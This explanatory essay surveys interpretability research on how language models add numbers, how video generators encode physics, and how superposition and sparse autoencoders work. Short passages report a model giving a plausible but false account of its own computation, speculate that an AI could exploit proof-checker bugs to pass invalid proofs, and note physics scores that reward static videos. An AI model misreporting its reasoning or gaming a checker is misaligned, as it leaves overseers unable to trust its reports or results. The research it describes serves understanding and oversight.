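$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

3. The output layer gives every possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. The angle for 37 is also 210.3°, so 37 gets the maximum score of 1.

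At a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct answer, 37. At $k = 14$, the angle for 45 is 3.2° away from the angle for 37, so 45 scores 0.998. But at $k = 35$ the two angles are nearly opposite, and 45 scores −0.99. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues found the cosines and sines of the total angle in the neurons' activity, where these values accounted for over 90% of the variation along the relevant directions. The researchers then tested whether the network used them. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among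 113 answers.

### From memorizing to the rule

Before the network learned this method, it got every training sum right but did badly on the other 70% of the table. Its accuracy on these unseen sums jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 passes, deleting the five frequencies did no harm, so the network was relying on memorized answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, deleting them did more and more damage, even though accuracy on unseen sums barely changed. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, while the network was losing its memorized answers, so testing it on unseen sums would not have revealed about 8,000 passes of progress towards the rule.

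The switch depended on weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Memorizing and rotating both bring the training loss close to zero, but rotating does it with smaller weights. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched. Weight decay therefore roughly favored more economical solutions, which prediction loss alone does not do.

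Other small networks learn the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that learned clock addition from pictures of numbers and used the same identities to combine periodic features. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small transformer had to look up the values of variables before adding them, and it used the same periodic mechanism whether the sum contained variables or plain numbers.

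### Numbers on a helix

A language model encounters sums scattered through ordinary text, and nobody trains it only to add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three mid-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. Each number was a single token, so the models couldn't simply work through the digits.

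In all three models, the activations for a number $a$ were close to a combination of nine quantities:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ and }\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\quad \text{for } T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

With one value of $T$, this describes a helix, which is shaped like a spiral staircase. The height gives the size of the number, and the angle gives its place in a repeating cycle. The cycle of 10 gives the last digit, and the cycle of 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. For 36 + 59, the cycle of 10 puts 36 at 216° and 59 at 324°. These add up to 540°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 180°, the position of 5. On the cycle of 100, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

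To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on sums such as 20 + 59, replaced the activations for 20 with the helix for 36, and measured how much the score for the new answer, 95, rose. At the most effective layer, the average rise was 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete activations of the replacement number and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms as the helix. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations altogether.

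GPT-J's attention layers copy the two helices to the last token of the prompt. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle step uses the same identities as the clock network, but they couldn't isolate it. The step could use a different method, since researchers have found one, the "Pizza" algorithm, even in some one-layer transformers. The helix for the sum also explained less of what happened in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, which probably uses other methods as well.

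A language model would add poorly if it used only the size of each number. GPT-J's activations contain a nearly perfect number line ($R^2$ of 0.997), but adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. A small error in position can turn 95 into 94 or 96. On a cycle of 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so a fair amount of noise can leave the last digit unchanged.

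GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. These errors are more likely to come from the final step, where the cycle of 10 raises the score of every number with the right last digit, than from a failure to carry. A failure to carry would make answers that are 10 too low more common when the last digits add up to more than 10, but they were no more common in those cases.

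### Neurons as rules of thumb

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had studied arithmetic in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. Their paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), described the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics". They started from individual neurons and covered subtraction, multiplication and division as well as addition. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

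One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons are active when, for example, the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many of these neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the most probable answer. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to rules like these. They chose the types of rule themselves and counted a 60% overlap between a neuron's activity and a rule as a match, so the matches are approximate.

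Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule cut accuracy from 95% to about 66% on average for problems that fit the rule, and by less for problems that didn't. Other rules made up for some of the loss. When the model made mistakes with all its neurons on, the matching neurons contributed less to the right answer. It didn't lack relevant rules, since slightly more neurons matched the problems it got wrong than those it got right.

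Snapshots of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training showed that it accumulated heuristics gradually, without a sudden shift like the clock network's. Heuristics already accounted for most of the arithmetic in the earliest snapshot that could do it well. The difference in data may explain this, since Nanda and colleagues found that the clock network's delay also disappeared when it had enough training sums.

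### How to build an attribution graph

Anthropic's researchers traced a single sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Their method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output and of their effects on each other. It takes six steps:

1. Train a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's neurons from their input. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a computation instead of rewriting activations. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.
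2. Run the model on a prompt and replace its neurons with the transcoder. Add whatever correction is needed to make the activations match the original exactly.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, and the contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

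where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection.

4. Discard the features and connections that have little influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and a fifth of the explanation.
5. Label the remaining features by looking at the inputs that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
6. Change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

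For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the sum, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other finds its last digit, combining "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5". The paths then meet to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit path relies on what the researchers call lookup-table features, each of which responds to a particular pair of endings, such as 6 and 9. There is a mathematical reason for this extra stage. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Let $f(x,y)$ be the total for the numbers $x$ and $y$. Because each number contributes separately,

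$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature that responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 makes the left side positive, which means it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, even though those don't add up to 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the network first has to recognize narrower combinations.

Experiments on the original model mostly agreed with the graph. Reversing the "ends in 6" features suppressed the last-digit path but left the size path nearly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92, so the features don't behave exactly as their labels describe.

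### What the graph leaves out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't show why the model drew on one token rather than another. When Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph linked its answer, "B", to the "B" in the prompt, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The graph also omits inactive features, even though the answer can depend on a feature being suppressed. The corrections from step 2 appear as unexplained inputs.

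A deeper problem is that the transcoder could produce the right activations through a different mechanism from the original neurons. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the original model and in its replacement, and found that the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. The experiments on the original model therefore matter more than the graph. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples are the successes.

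### Whether these accounts compete

The three accounts mostly describe the same kind of computation in different terms. A neuron that responds to even numbers uses the helix's cycle of 2, and the lookup feature for 6 and 9 combines two positions on the cycle of 10. Ameisen and colleagues call the helix work complementary to theirs, and say their method turns the bag of heuristics into a "graph of heuristics" by showing how the rules build on each other. Two paths would also explain GPT-J's errors of exactly 10, if one path gave the correct last digit and the other a slightly wrong estimate of size, but nobody has traced those errors with a graph.

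The studies disagree about how much the helix covers. Some features in Haiku respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, and cycles don't describe these features well. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the helix was less effective than a general-purpose summary of the same size for division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. The helix is probably one important part of how these models represent numbers.

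Periodic features are also weak evidence on their own. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found them in number representations throughout the language models it compared, but only certain combinations of data, architecture, tokenizer and training method arranged them in a form that a linear readout could separate. In models trained only on addition, a tokenizer that split long numbers into several tokens forced the network to solve sums that wrap around like hours on a clock, which produced circles. With one token per number, whether circles appeared depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

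The distinction between an algorithm and a set of heuristics matters most for long numbers, because the schoolbook method works for any length, while rules for numbers under 1,000 may not work for longer ones. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that handle each digit separately might work differently. According to *Close enough?* (2026), earlier work on ten-digit sums found that errors tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between digits. Those models seem to represent something like a carry, but imprecisely.

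### The same features in other tasks

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also works outside sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a list of scientific citations, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so volume 36 is from 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute at which a measurement ended.

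*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked about hours, days or months, the model first computes an ordinary sum and then converts it to the right cycle. To find the month four months after October, it would compute 10 + 4 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. The clock network does this in one step, but Llama can reuse its general adding mechanism, and the researchers traced the relevant features to 28 neurons. This is fairly good evidence that the adding features transfer between tasks, but it doesn't show that they would work in an unfamiliar one, because citations and calendar questions are common in training text.

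### The model's own explanation

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That method is correct, but the model didn't use it. The graph for its answer contained the same two paths as before and no such procedure.

Haiku learned to add and to explain addition from different parts of the training signal. It learned to explain by imitating explanations written by people, most of whom learned to carry at school. It learned to add because doing so reduced its loss, and nothing in that process required its method to match those explanations. Its explanation can therefore be a surface pattern even when it computes the answer.

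This is only one example, from a small model that answered without writing out any steps. If a model writes down each step and uses the result in the next, its text is part of the computation. But Lindsey and colleagues found other cases in which written reasoning didn't match the internal process. Models do have some usable information about themselves. The same paper describes features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones and suppress Haiku's default tendency to say it can't answer. That circuit affects whether the model answers, but doesn't give it access to how it adds.

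### What the proofs of 2026 rule out

The models in these studies date from 2021 to 2024, and some made mistakes with two-digit sums. Current models can prove major theorems. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on October 6. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard method of approximation is NP-hard (as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution). This proof and some of the others come with a version for Lean, a program that checks each step against formal rules.

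In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). The title ironically refers to a 2021 label for language models as machines that repeat text without understanding it. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture from the 1970s about the limits of computing with addition and multiplication, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). The two proofs appeared on the same day but gave different numerical bounds.

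These results rule out the general claim that generative models only copy surface features of their training data. The training data couldn't have contained proofs that no one had found. One of OpenAI's results concerned a question in quantum computing that Aaronson helped pose in 2007. Most experts expected the opposite result, so imitating their opinion would have led the model away from the one it found. Lean rejects a proof at the first invalid step, even if the proof resembles a correct one.

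The writing and citations were the weakest part of the Unique Games paper. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper nearly impossible to read without AI help and its citations often irrelevant. But she also said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A system that had learned only how mathematics papers look should have produced fluent prose and familiar references around an argument that didn't work.

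The proofs don't show which internal features the models used to find them. A model could represent mathematical structure in a compact, general form, or it could combine a vast number of narrow rules, as the smaller models do for arithmetic, and check the results as it goes. Attribution graphs can't yet show which is true, since they explained only about a quarter of much simpler prompts in a much smaller model.

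It is also unclear how much depends on the checker. Aaronson writes that by November 20, several AI results without Lean certificates had needed to be retracted, but none with them had. Models can evidently still produce arguments that look right and aren't, and Lean filters these out. But filtering alone can't find a proof. With only ten options at each of 100 steps, there would be $10^{100}$ candidates, far too many to test, so the model has to be very good at proposing steps likely to lead to a proof. Lean supplies a standard of correctness that ordinary next-token training lacks. If developers also train a model on the results of Lean's checks, its weights may come to encode some of that standard.

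Bugs in Lean's core have in the past allowed "proofs" that 0 = 1. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws, though he sees no sign that this has happened. Lean also doesn't explain proofs, and the day after OpenAI's release, people understood almost none of the 372 proofs.

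## Video generators and the laws of motion

Simple motion, like addition, is easy to check, because a rolling ball's current position and speed determine where it will be a second later. Most video generators are diffusion models that denoise all the frames of a clip together. Their training loss doesn't single out mass, speed or gravity, but OpenAI suggested in a 2024 report on its video generator Sora that such models could learn physical rules and simulate the world.

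### Inside and outside the training range

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tests whether video generators learn the laws of motion. The researchers trained generators from scratch on simulated two-dimensional videos. One set shows a ball moving at constant speed, another shows two balls colliding without losing energy, and a third shows a ball moving sideways as it falls. The generator receives the first three of 32 frames, which are enough to determine the velocities, and produces the rest. A program then locates the balls in the generated frames and compares their velocities with the simulator's.

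A model with 310 million weights was trained on 3 million videos of a moving ball, in which the only law was that the ball keeps its velocity. The balls had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 units and speeds from 1 to 4. On new videos within those ranges, the model's average velocity error was 0.012. The measuring program alone had an error of 0.010, so the model was nearly perfect. With sizes or speeds outside the ranges, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large.

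More data didn't reliably reduce error outside the ranges. A medium-sized model's error there was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a generator already trained on internet video. After fine-tuning, its error was 0.05 inside the ranges and 0.91 outside them.

The models were much better at new combinations of familiar objects. In a second simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and other balls, which gives 70 combinations. Ten people judged whether generated videos of ten held-out combinations obeyed the laws of physics. They rejected 67% of the videos from a model trained on 6 combinations, 18% from one trained on 30, and 10% from one trained on 60. Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training data matters more than the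 amount. But the number of training videos also grew, from 600,000 to 6 million, so this comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

The models could also fill small gaps in their training data. After training only on very slow and very fast balls, a model shown a ball of medium speed tended to slow it down or speed it up to match one of the two groups. When the researchers narrowed the gap, the model got most of the missing speeds right. In collisions, errors were small for combinations of speeds surrounded by training examples and large for combinations outside them.

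### Imitating the nearest case

Kang and colleagues explain these results as case-based imitation, in which a model facing an unfamiliar situation copies the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. They trained one model on videos of fast balls moving from left to right and another on the same videos plus their mirror images. They then gave each model three frames of a slow ball to continue. The first model made the ball move too fast. The second sometimes made it turn round right after the given frames, which violates the law of inertia but resembles the mirrored videos. At the lowest test speed, the ball moves only about three pixels over the three frames, so they contain little evidence of its direction.

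This raises the question of which features make one case similar to another. To find out, Kang and colleagues set color, size, velocity and shape against each other in pairs. For color and shape, the experiment went like this:

1. Train a model on videos of red balls and blue squares.
2. Give it the first frames of a blue ball or a red square, neither of which appeared in training.
3. See which feature changes in the generated frames.

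In all 1,400 tests, the model kept the object's color and changed its shape, so a blue ball became a blue square and a red square became a red ball. When color conflicted with size, it kept the color in all 202 tests. The full order of priority was color, size, velocity, then shape.

When tested on a continuous range of sizes and speeds, the models mostly preserved both, but slightly favored size at the extremes. Color affected velocity much more than size did. A model trained on slow red balls and fast blue ones made slow blue balls move far too fast. Predictions stayed accurate when all the balls were red, because color and speed did not conflict.

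This is probably because the loss compares images, and some features change an image more than others. A ball that just fits inside a square covers 79% of it, so turning one into the other changes about a fifth of the square's pixels, while a new color changes every pixel of the object. Kang and colleagues tested this with rings and balls, which differ by many more pixels. The model sometimes turned a red ring into a red ball and sometimes into a blue ring, so it no longer always kept the color and changed the shape.

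The number of pixels changed doesn't explain every result, though. In the test of color against size, models trained on small red balls and large blue ones were given a small blue ball. The large balls had twice the radius of the small ones, so enlarging the ball changed three times as many pixels as turning it red would have, yet the models enlarged it. Kang and colleagues suspect that what matters is distance in the compressed form of the video on which the generator works. The order of features stayed the same when they switched to another model's compression network.

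A physicist predicting where a ball will go would use its velocity and ignore its color. In these video generators, color has the most influence on the prediction and velocity only the third most, and nothing in their training indicated that this order was wrong.

### Plausibility inside V-JEPA 2

Kang and colleagues judged their models only by the videos they produced. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked inside two families of video models, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. During training, Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts an internal representation of hidden parts of a video, not their pixels, so it is not a video generator.

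The main test used IntPhys, a set of matched videos of possible and impossible events. For example, an object passes behind a screen normally in one video and vanishes in the other. Linear probes on the early layers of V-JEPA 2 could barely distinguish possible videos from impossible ones. About a third of the way through the network, probe accuracy jumped from near 50% to between 85% and 95%. It peaked in the middle layers and then declined. In separate videos of a moving ball, speed and acceleration were readable from the first layers, but direction became readable only about a third of the way through, where accuracy on IntPhys had jumped.

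In V-JEPA 2, the activation patterns for direction and for plausibility barely overlap. Unlike a physics engine, then, the model apparently doesn't use the same direction variable for every task. Joseph and colleagues therefore compare its representation to a set of task-specific heuristics.

They also stopped attention heads around the one-third point from drawing on nearby parts of the video. The $R^2$ for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 61.7%, while accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed. In a second intervention, they tried to change the encoded direction of motion. Pushing the activations along a single probe direction left an error of more than 80°, but pushing along dozens of directions together brought the error below 0.5°. Probes measured the result in both cases, so these interventions show how the model encodes motion but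 not whether it uses that encoding to make predictions.

A model's prediction errors are better evidence that it uses information about plausibility, since they should then be larger for impossible events. According to *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), the original V-JEPA identified the plausible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs without any training for the task, but in only 62% of pairs from another benchmark, InfLevel. Comparable models that predict pixels did about as well as chance. Yet Joseph and colleagues could read plausibility from the largest VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing pixels. A model can therefore encode plausibility without its pixel predictions reflecting it.

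### Whether video generators know more than they show

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about actual generators in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, writing in the subtitle that models "know more than they show". They studied small versions of three open generators, Wan, CogVideoX and LTX. To get activations for an existing video, they ran each generator's procedure backwards, from the finished video to noise. They then used linear probes on the activations to classify videos as possible or impossible.

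The probes averaged 81.27% accuracy for Wan across IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.36% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Both figures are averages over all layers, which probably understates V-JEPA 2's performance because its early layers contain little readable information about plausibility. The same kind of probe scored 50% on the compressed video that the generators receive as input, so Esmati and colleagues concluded that the generators construct the plausibility information themselves.

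Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time during generation and used the probes to score the resulting videos. In Wan, adding noise to the early layers reduced plausibility most, although the signal was easiest to read around layer 22 of 30. But noise disrupts everything a layer computes, and the probes' scores are imperfect. The researchers describe their results as mainly correlational. They also ran the probes on finished videos that already showed the impossible event. Recognizing that an object has vanished doesn't require the ability to keep it in place while generating a video.

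Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, probed the activations of larger generators for speed, momentum and gravity instead of a yes-or-no judgment. They used simulated videos of rolling, colliding and flying objects, with noise added. Probes on the activations predicted gravity with an $R^2$ at least 0.40 higher than the same kind of probe on the model's input, even when the input contained little noise. Most of the information was in the 1–2% of tokens around the moving object. When the researchers pushed the activations along the directions for rolling left or right, the ball in the generated video changed direction. This is the clearest evidence that a generator uses one of its encoded motion variables, but it doesn't show that the model uses a law of motion.

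In November, *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* challenged the comparison behind such claims of hidden knowledge. Ghorbani (2026) points out that at every step, a diffusion model estimates the finished result from its activations and its noisy input. A probe may do better on the activations than on that estimate simply because the information is easier to read there. The activations show hidden knowledge only if they add information that an equally careful reading of the estimate would miss.

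Ghorbani looked for such knowledge in generators of human movement, which output joint positions, so a program can calculate balance and falling exactly. A fifth of the way through generation, a linear probe on the activations predicted the final motion's balance with an $R^2$ of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for balance calculated directly from the model's estimate of that motion. With equally flexible, carefully tuned probes on both, however, the estimate scored 0.889 and the activations 0.863, and combining them was no better than using the estimate alone. Adding the activations helped only in predicting how fast a jumping body falls, where it raised $R^2$ from 0.35 to 0.43, and this advantage had mostly disappeared by 60% of the way through.

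Ghorbani also rechecked Wan's compressed input, in which Esmati and colleagues had found no sign of whether a video was plausible. Linear probes again did little better than chance. But when Ghorbani gave them the absolute size of the change between frames in each of 16 regions, they picked the possible video in 77.9% of IntPhys pairs. The input already contained the information, but linear probes had missed it because they can't compute absolute values. The generator probably still makes that information much easier to read, since even the best probe on the input classified only 62.1% of single videos correctly.

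These results provide good evidence that video generators encode physical information and some evidence that they use it. The evidence that they represent physics correctly even when their videos get it wrong is much weaker.

### Reading a state and setting it

The user of a conventional simulator can change its state, for example by moving a ball, and rerun the scene. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) tests whether the same is possible with a trained network. The researchers trained identical small transformers on Othello and on a world of two discs moving at constant velocity. The disc network receives each frame as a single row of pixels and predicts the next row.

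They edited the activations in two ways. The first method pushes the activations along a probe's direction, as in the earlier Othello edits. The second uses a reverse map, a small network that turns a desired state into activations, and replaces the original activations at one layer with the network's output. An edit scores +1 if the next prediction matches the edited world and −1 if it matches the unedited one.

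| World | How well a linear probe reads the state (1 is perfect) | Edit using the probe | Edit using the reverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, ordinary rules | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Othello without color changes | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Moving discs, 128 pixels | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |
| Moving discs, 8 pixels | 0.886 | +0.21 | +0.71 |

In the second row, the probe reads the board perfectly, but neither edit works. Without color changes, each square can only ever hold one color, so the network can predict every move without representing color separately from the square.

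The probe could read the discs' positions, but pushing the activations towards a new position barely affected the next frame. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that the network shifts its recent frames and gradually refines a drawing of the next one, without using positions in the calculation at all. The reverse map works because it writes a partly finished drawing into the network. This network is tiny and isn't a diffusion model, so large video generators may work differently.

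This explanation resembles the one for networks that group Othello boards by their legal moves. In both cases, a network needs to keep only the distinctions that its predictions require. Brodjian and colleagues tested a remedy that the explanation suggests. They trained a new version of the disc network to draw each frame from a changing viewpoint, which it was given only after its internal state was fixed, so a single partly drawn frame no longer suited every viewpoint. With 8 pixels, the score for edits using the probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The improvement disappeared when the drawing step had access to all the earlier frames, as the explanation predicts.

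### Current models on physical tests

*YoCausal* (Xie, Li et al., 2026) tests whether video generators treat real videos as less likely when they run backwards. It adds the same noise to the forward and reversed versions of 1,232 videos and compares the generators' denoising losses. Several of the 13 open generators had a higher loss on the reversed version significantly more often than chance, but some did so less than half the time. People were better than the generators at judging the direction of time in every category except human actions.

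A model could pass this test by learning typical patterns of movement. Xie and colleagues therefore also compared videos that show a clear cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, with videos that don't, such as a car driving along a road. LTX-Video and HunyuanVideo were good at detecting reversal but did poorly on this second measure. Wan2.2-A14B did best overall. Models with more weights tended to rank higher, while rankings for visual appeal were almost unrelated to these rankings. Scale therefore seems to help with everyday footage, although it didn't help Kang's models outside their training range.

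*NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models that take images and text as input on questions about forces, collisions and materials in simulated scenes. It doesn't evaluate generated video, though it is often mentioned alongside tests that do. Most models scored between 25% and 35% on the four-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 generally did best, and both companies have since released newer models.

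Neither benchmark covers the leading commercial video generators. Kneifl and colleagues review tests that do examine generated videos and find that the videos consistently look plausible but fail under closer inspection. Commercial models rank above open ones in some of these tests, while the rankings are mixed in others.

### Using video generators as simulators

Robot developers would most want a simulator for events that are rare or dangerous to film, such as a heavy object slipping from a gripper. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that video generators are least reliable in these cases, because the nearest training example may behave differently. A robot trained on such videos could learn to expect the wrong outcome, and its developers might not notice the error if the videos looked realistic. Kang and colleagues recommend training data that cover more combinations of speeds, objects,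 camera angles and tasks. This should leave fewer unfamiliar cases, though no dataset will cover them all.

A simulator must also respond correctly when its user changes something. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of a generated video in which an apple falls. The model may represent the dynamics, or it may show the apple falling only because the text prompt mentioned it. Changing the apple's height or initial push would be a better test. Brodjian's experiment with viewpoints suggests that training on a robot's actions might encourage a more useful internal state, since actions, like viewpoints, come from outside the scene. However, the experiment didn't include robots.

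If physical information can be read from a model, developers can use it to select better videos. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) uses V-JEPA 2 to score a generated video higher when its later frames match the model's predictions from the earlier ones. These scores can reward the wrong videos, such as motionless scenes, which are very easy to predict. *PhysForce* (2026) trains a generator with a similar score and has to filter out static and visually degraded videos for this reason.

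Checking a video before it is finished may not save much computation. In Ghorbani's movement generators, checking the model's own estimate a fifth of the way through caught about half of the motions in which the body would float above the ground. Stopping those early saved less than a tenth of the computation needed to finish every motion and then discard the bad ones. Choosing among candidates also can't help when all of them are wrong, which is likely if the generator keeps copying the same unsuitable training case.

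The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video generators capture patterns that accompany physical behavior but don't enforce physical laws. It suggests combining a generator with a conventional physics engine. For training robots, this currently looks safer than using the generator alone, with the engine calculating motion and contact and the generator supplying realistic, varied images.

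## The cat-and-car neuron, and whether a network's features can be read

Researchers could look for velocity inside a video generator because they already knew what velocity was and could measure it in every clip. Nobody has a list of most of the features a large model has learned, so researchers have to start from the network's parts and work out what each one responds to. The obvious part to start with is the neuron, which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and outputs one number. In most designs, that number is zero or close to zero when the total is negative.

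InceptionV1 is a Google network from 2014 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls the attempt to reverse-engineer it the original project of mechanistic interpretability. A group at OpenAI, including Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, collected the pictures that activated each neuron most, generated others that activated it even more, and traced the weights between neurons. Much of this worked. Some early neurons responded to curves at particular angles, and a later one detected cars from windows above and wheels below.

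Other neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, and researchers call them polysemantic. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description of the most famous one, which responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Such neurons make it much harder to trace a circuit. When this one is active, the picture might contain a cat or a car, and a strong connection from it to a later neuron could carry information about either.

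### More features than neurons

The leading explanation was superposition. If every neuron stood for one feature, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 features. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons, and letting the directions overlap.

The smallest example has two neurons and three features. Two neurons give two activations, which we can draw as a point on a flat sheet. The three features get directions 120 degrees apart:

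$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If the features have strengths $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the activations are $x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3$. To read a feature back, the next layer measures how far $x$ extends in that feature's direction. Since the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, the reading for feature 1 is

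$$d_1 \cdot x = f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2 - \tfrac12 f_3$$

When only feature 1 is active, at full strength, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings are negative, so a neuron that outputs zero for negative totals removes them. In this case, the network stores three features in two numbers without error. When features 1 and 2 are both fully active, each reads only 0.5. When all three are fully active, they cancel out, and the activations are the same as when none is active.

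The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 3 cases out of 10,000. That rises to half of all cases if each is active half the time. In a larger layer of 1,000 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03 instead of 0.5, so the layer can hold many more than 1,000 features with little interference.

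Someone who studied the two neurons separately would find both polysemantic. The first has an activation of 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. The second has an activation of about 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3. Which features share a neuron is also more or less arbitrary. On this account, cats and cars may share a neuron only because they seldom appear together, so knowing that it responds to cats wouldn't help anyone guess that it also responds to cars.

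Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that researchers observe polysemanticity, and that superposition is only one explanation for it. For example, two neurons could represent two features as directions at right angles to each other, each tilted 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Each neuron would respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons and the features don't interfere.

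### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, researchers need to find the directions, and no one knows in advance what they are or how many there are. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn them from the activations alone. Let $x$ be the activations at one point in the model, a list of $n$ numbers. The autoencoder has $m$ dictionary entries, usually many more than $n$, and works in two stages:

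$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\bigr)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

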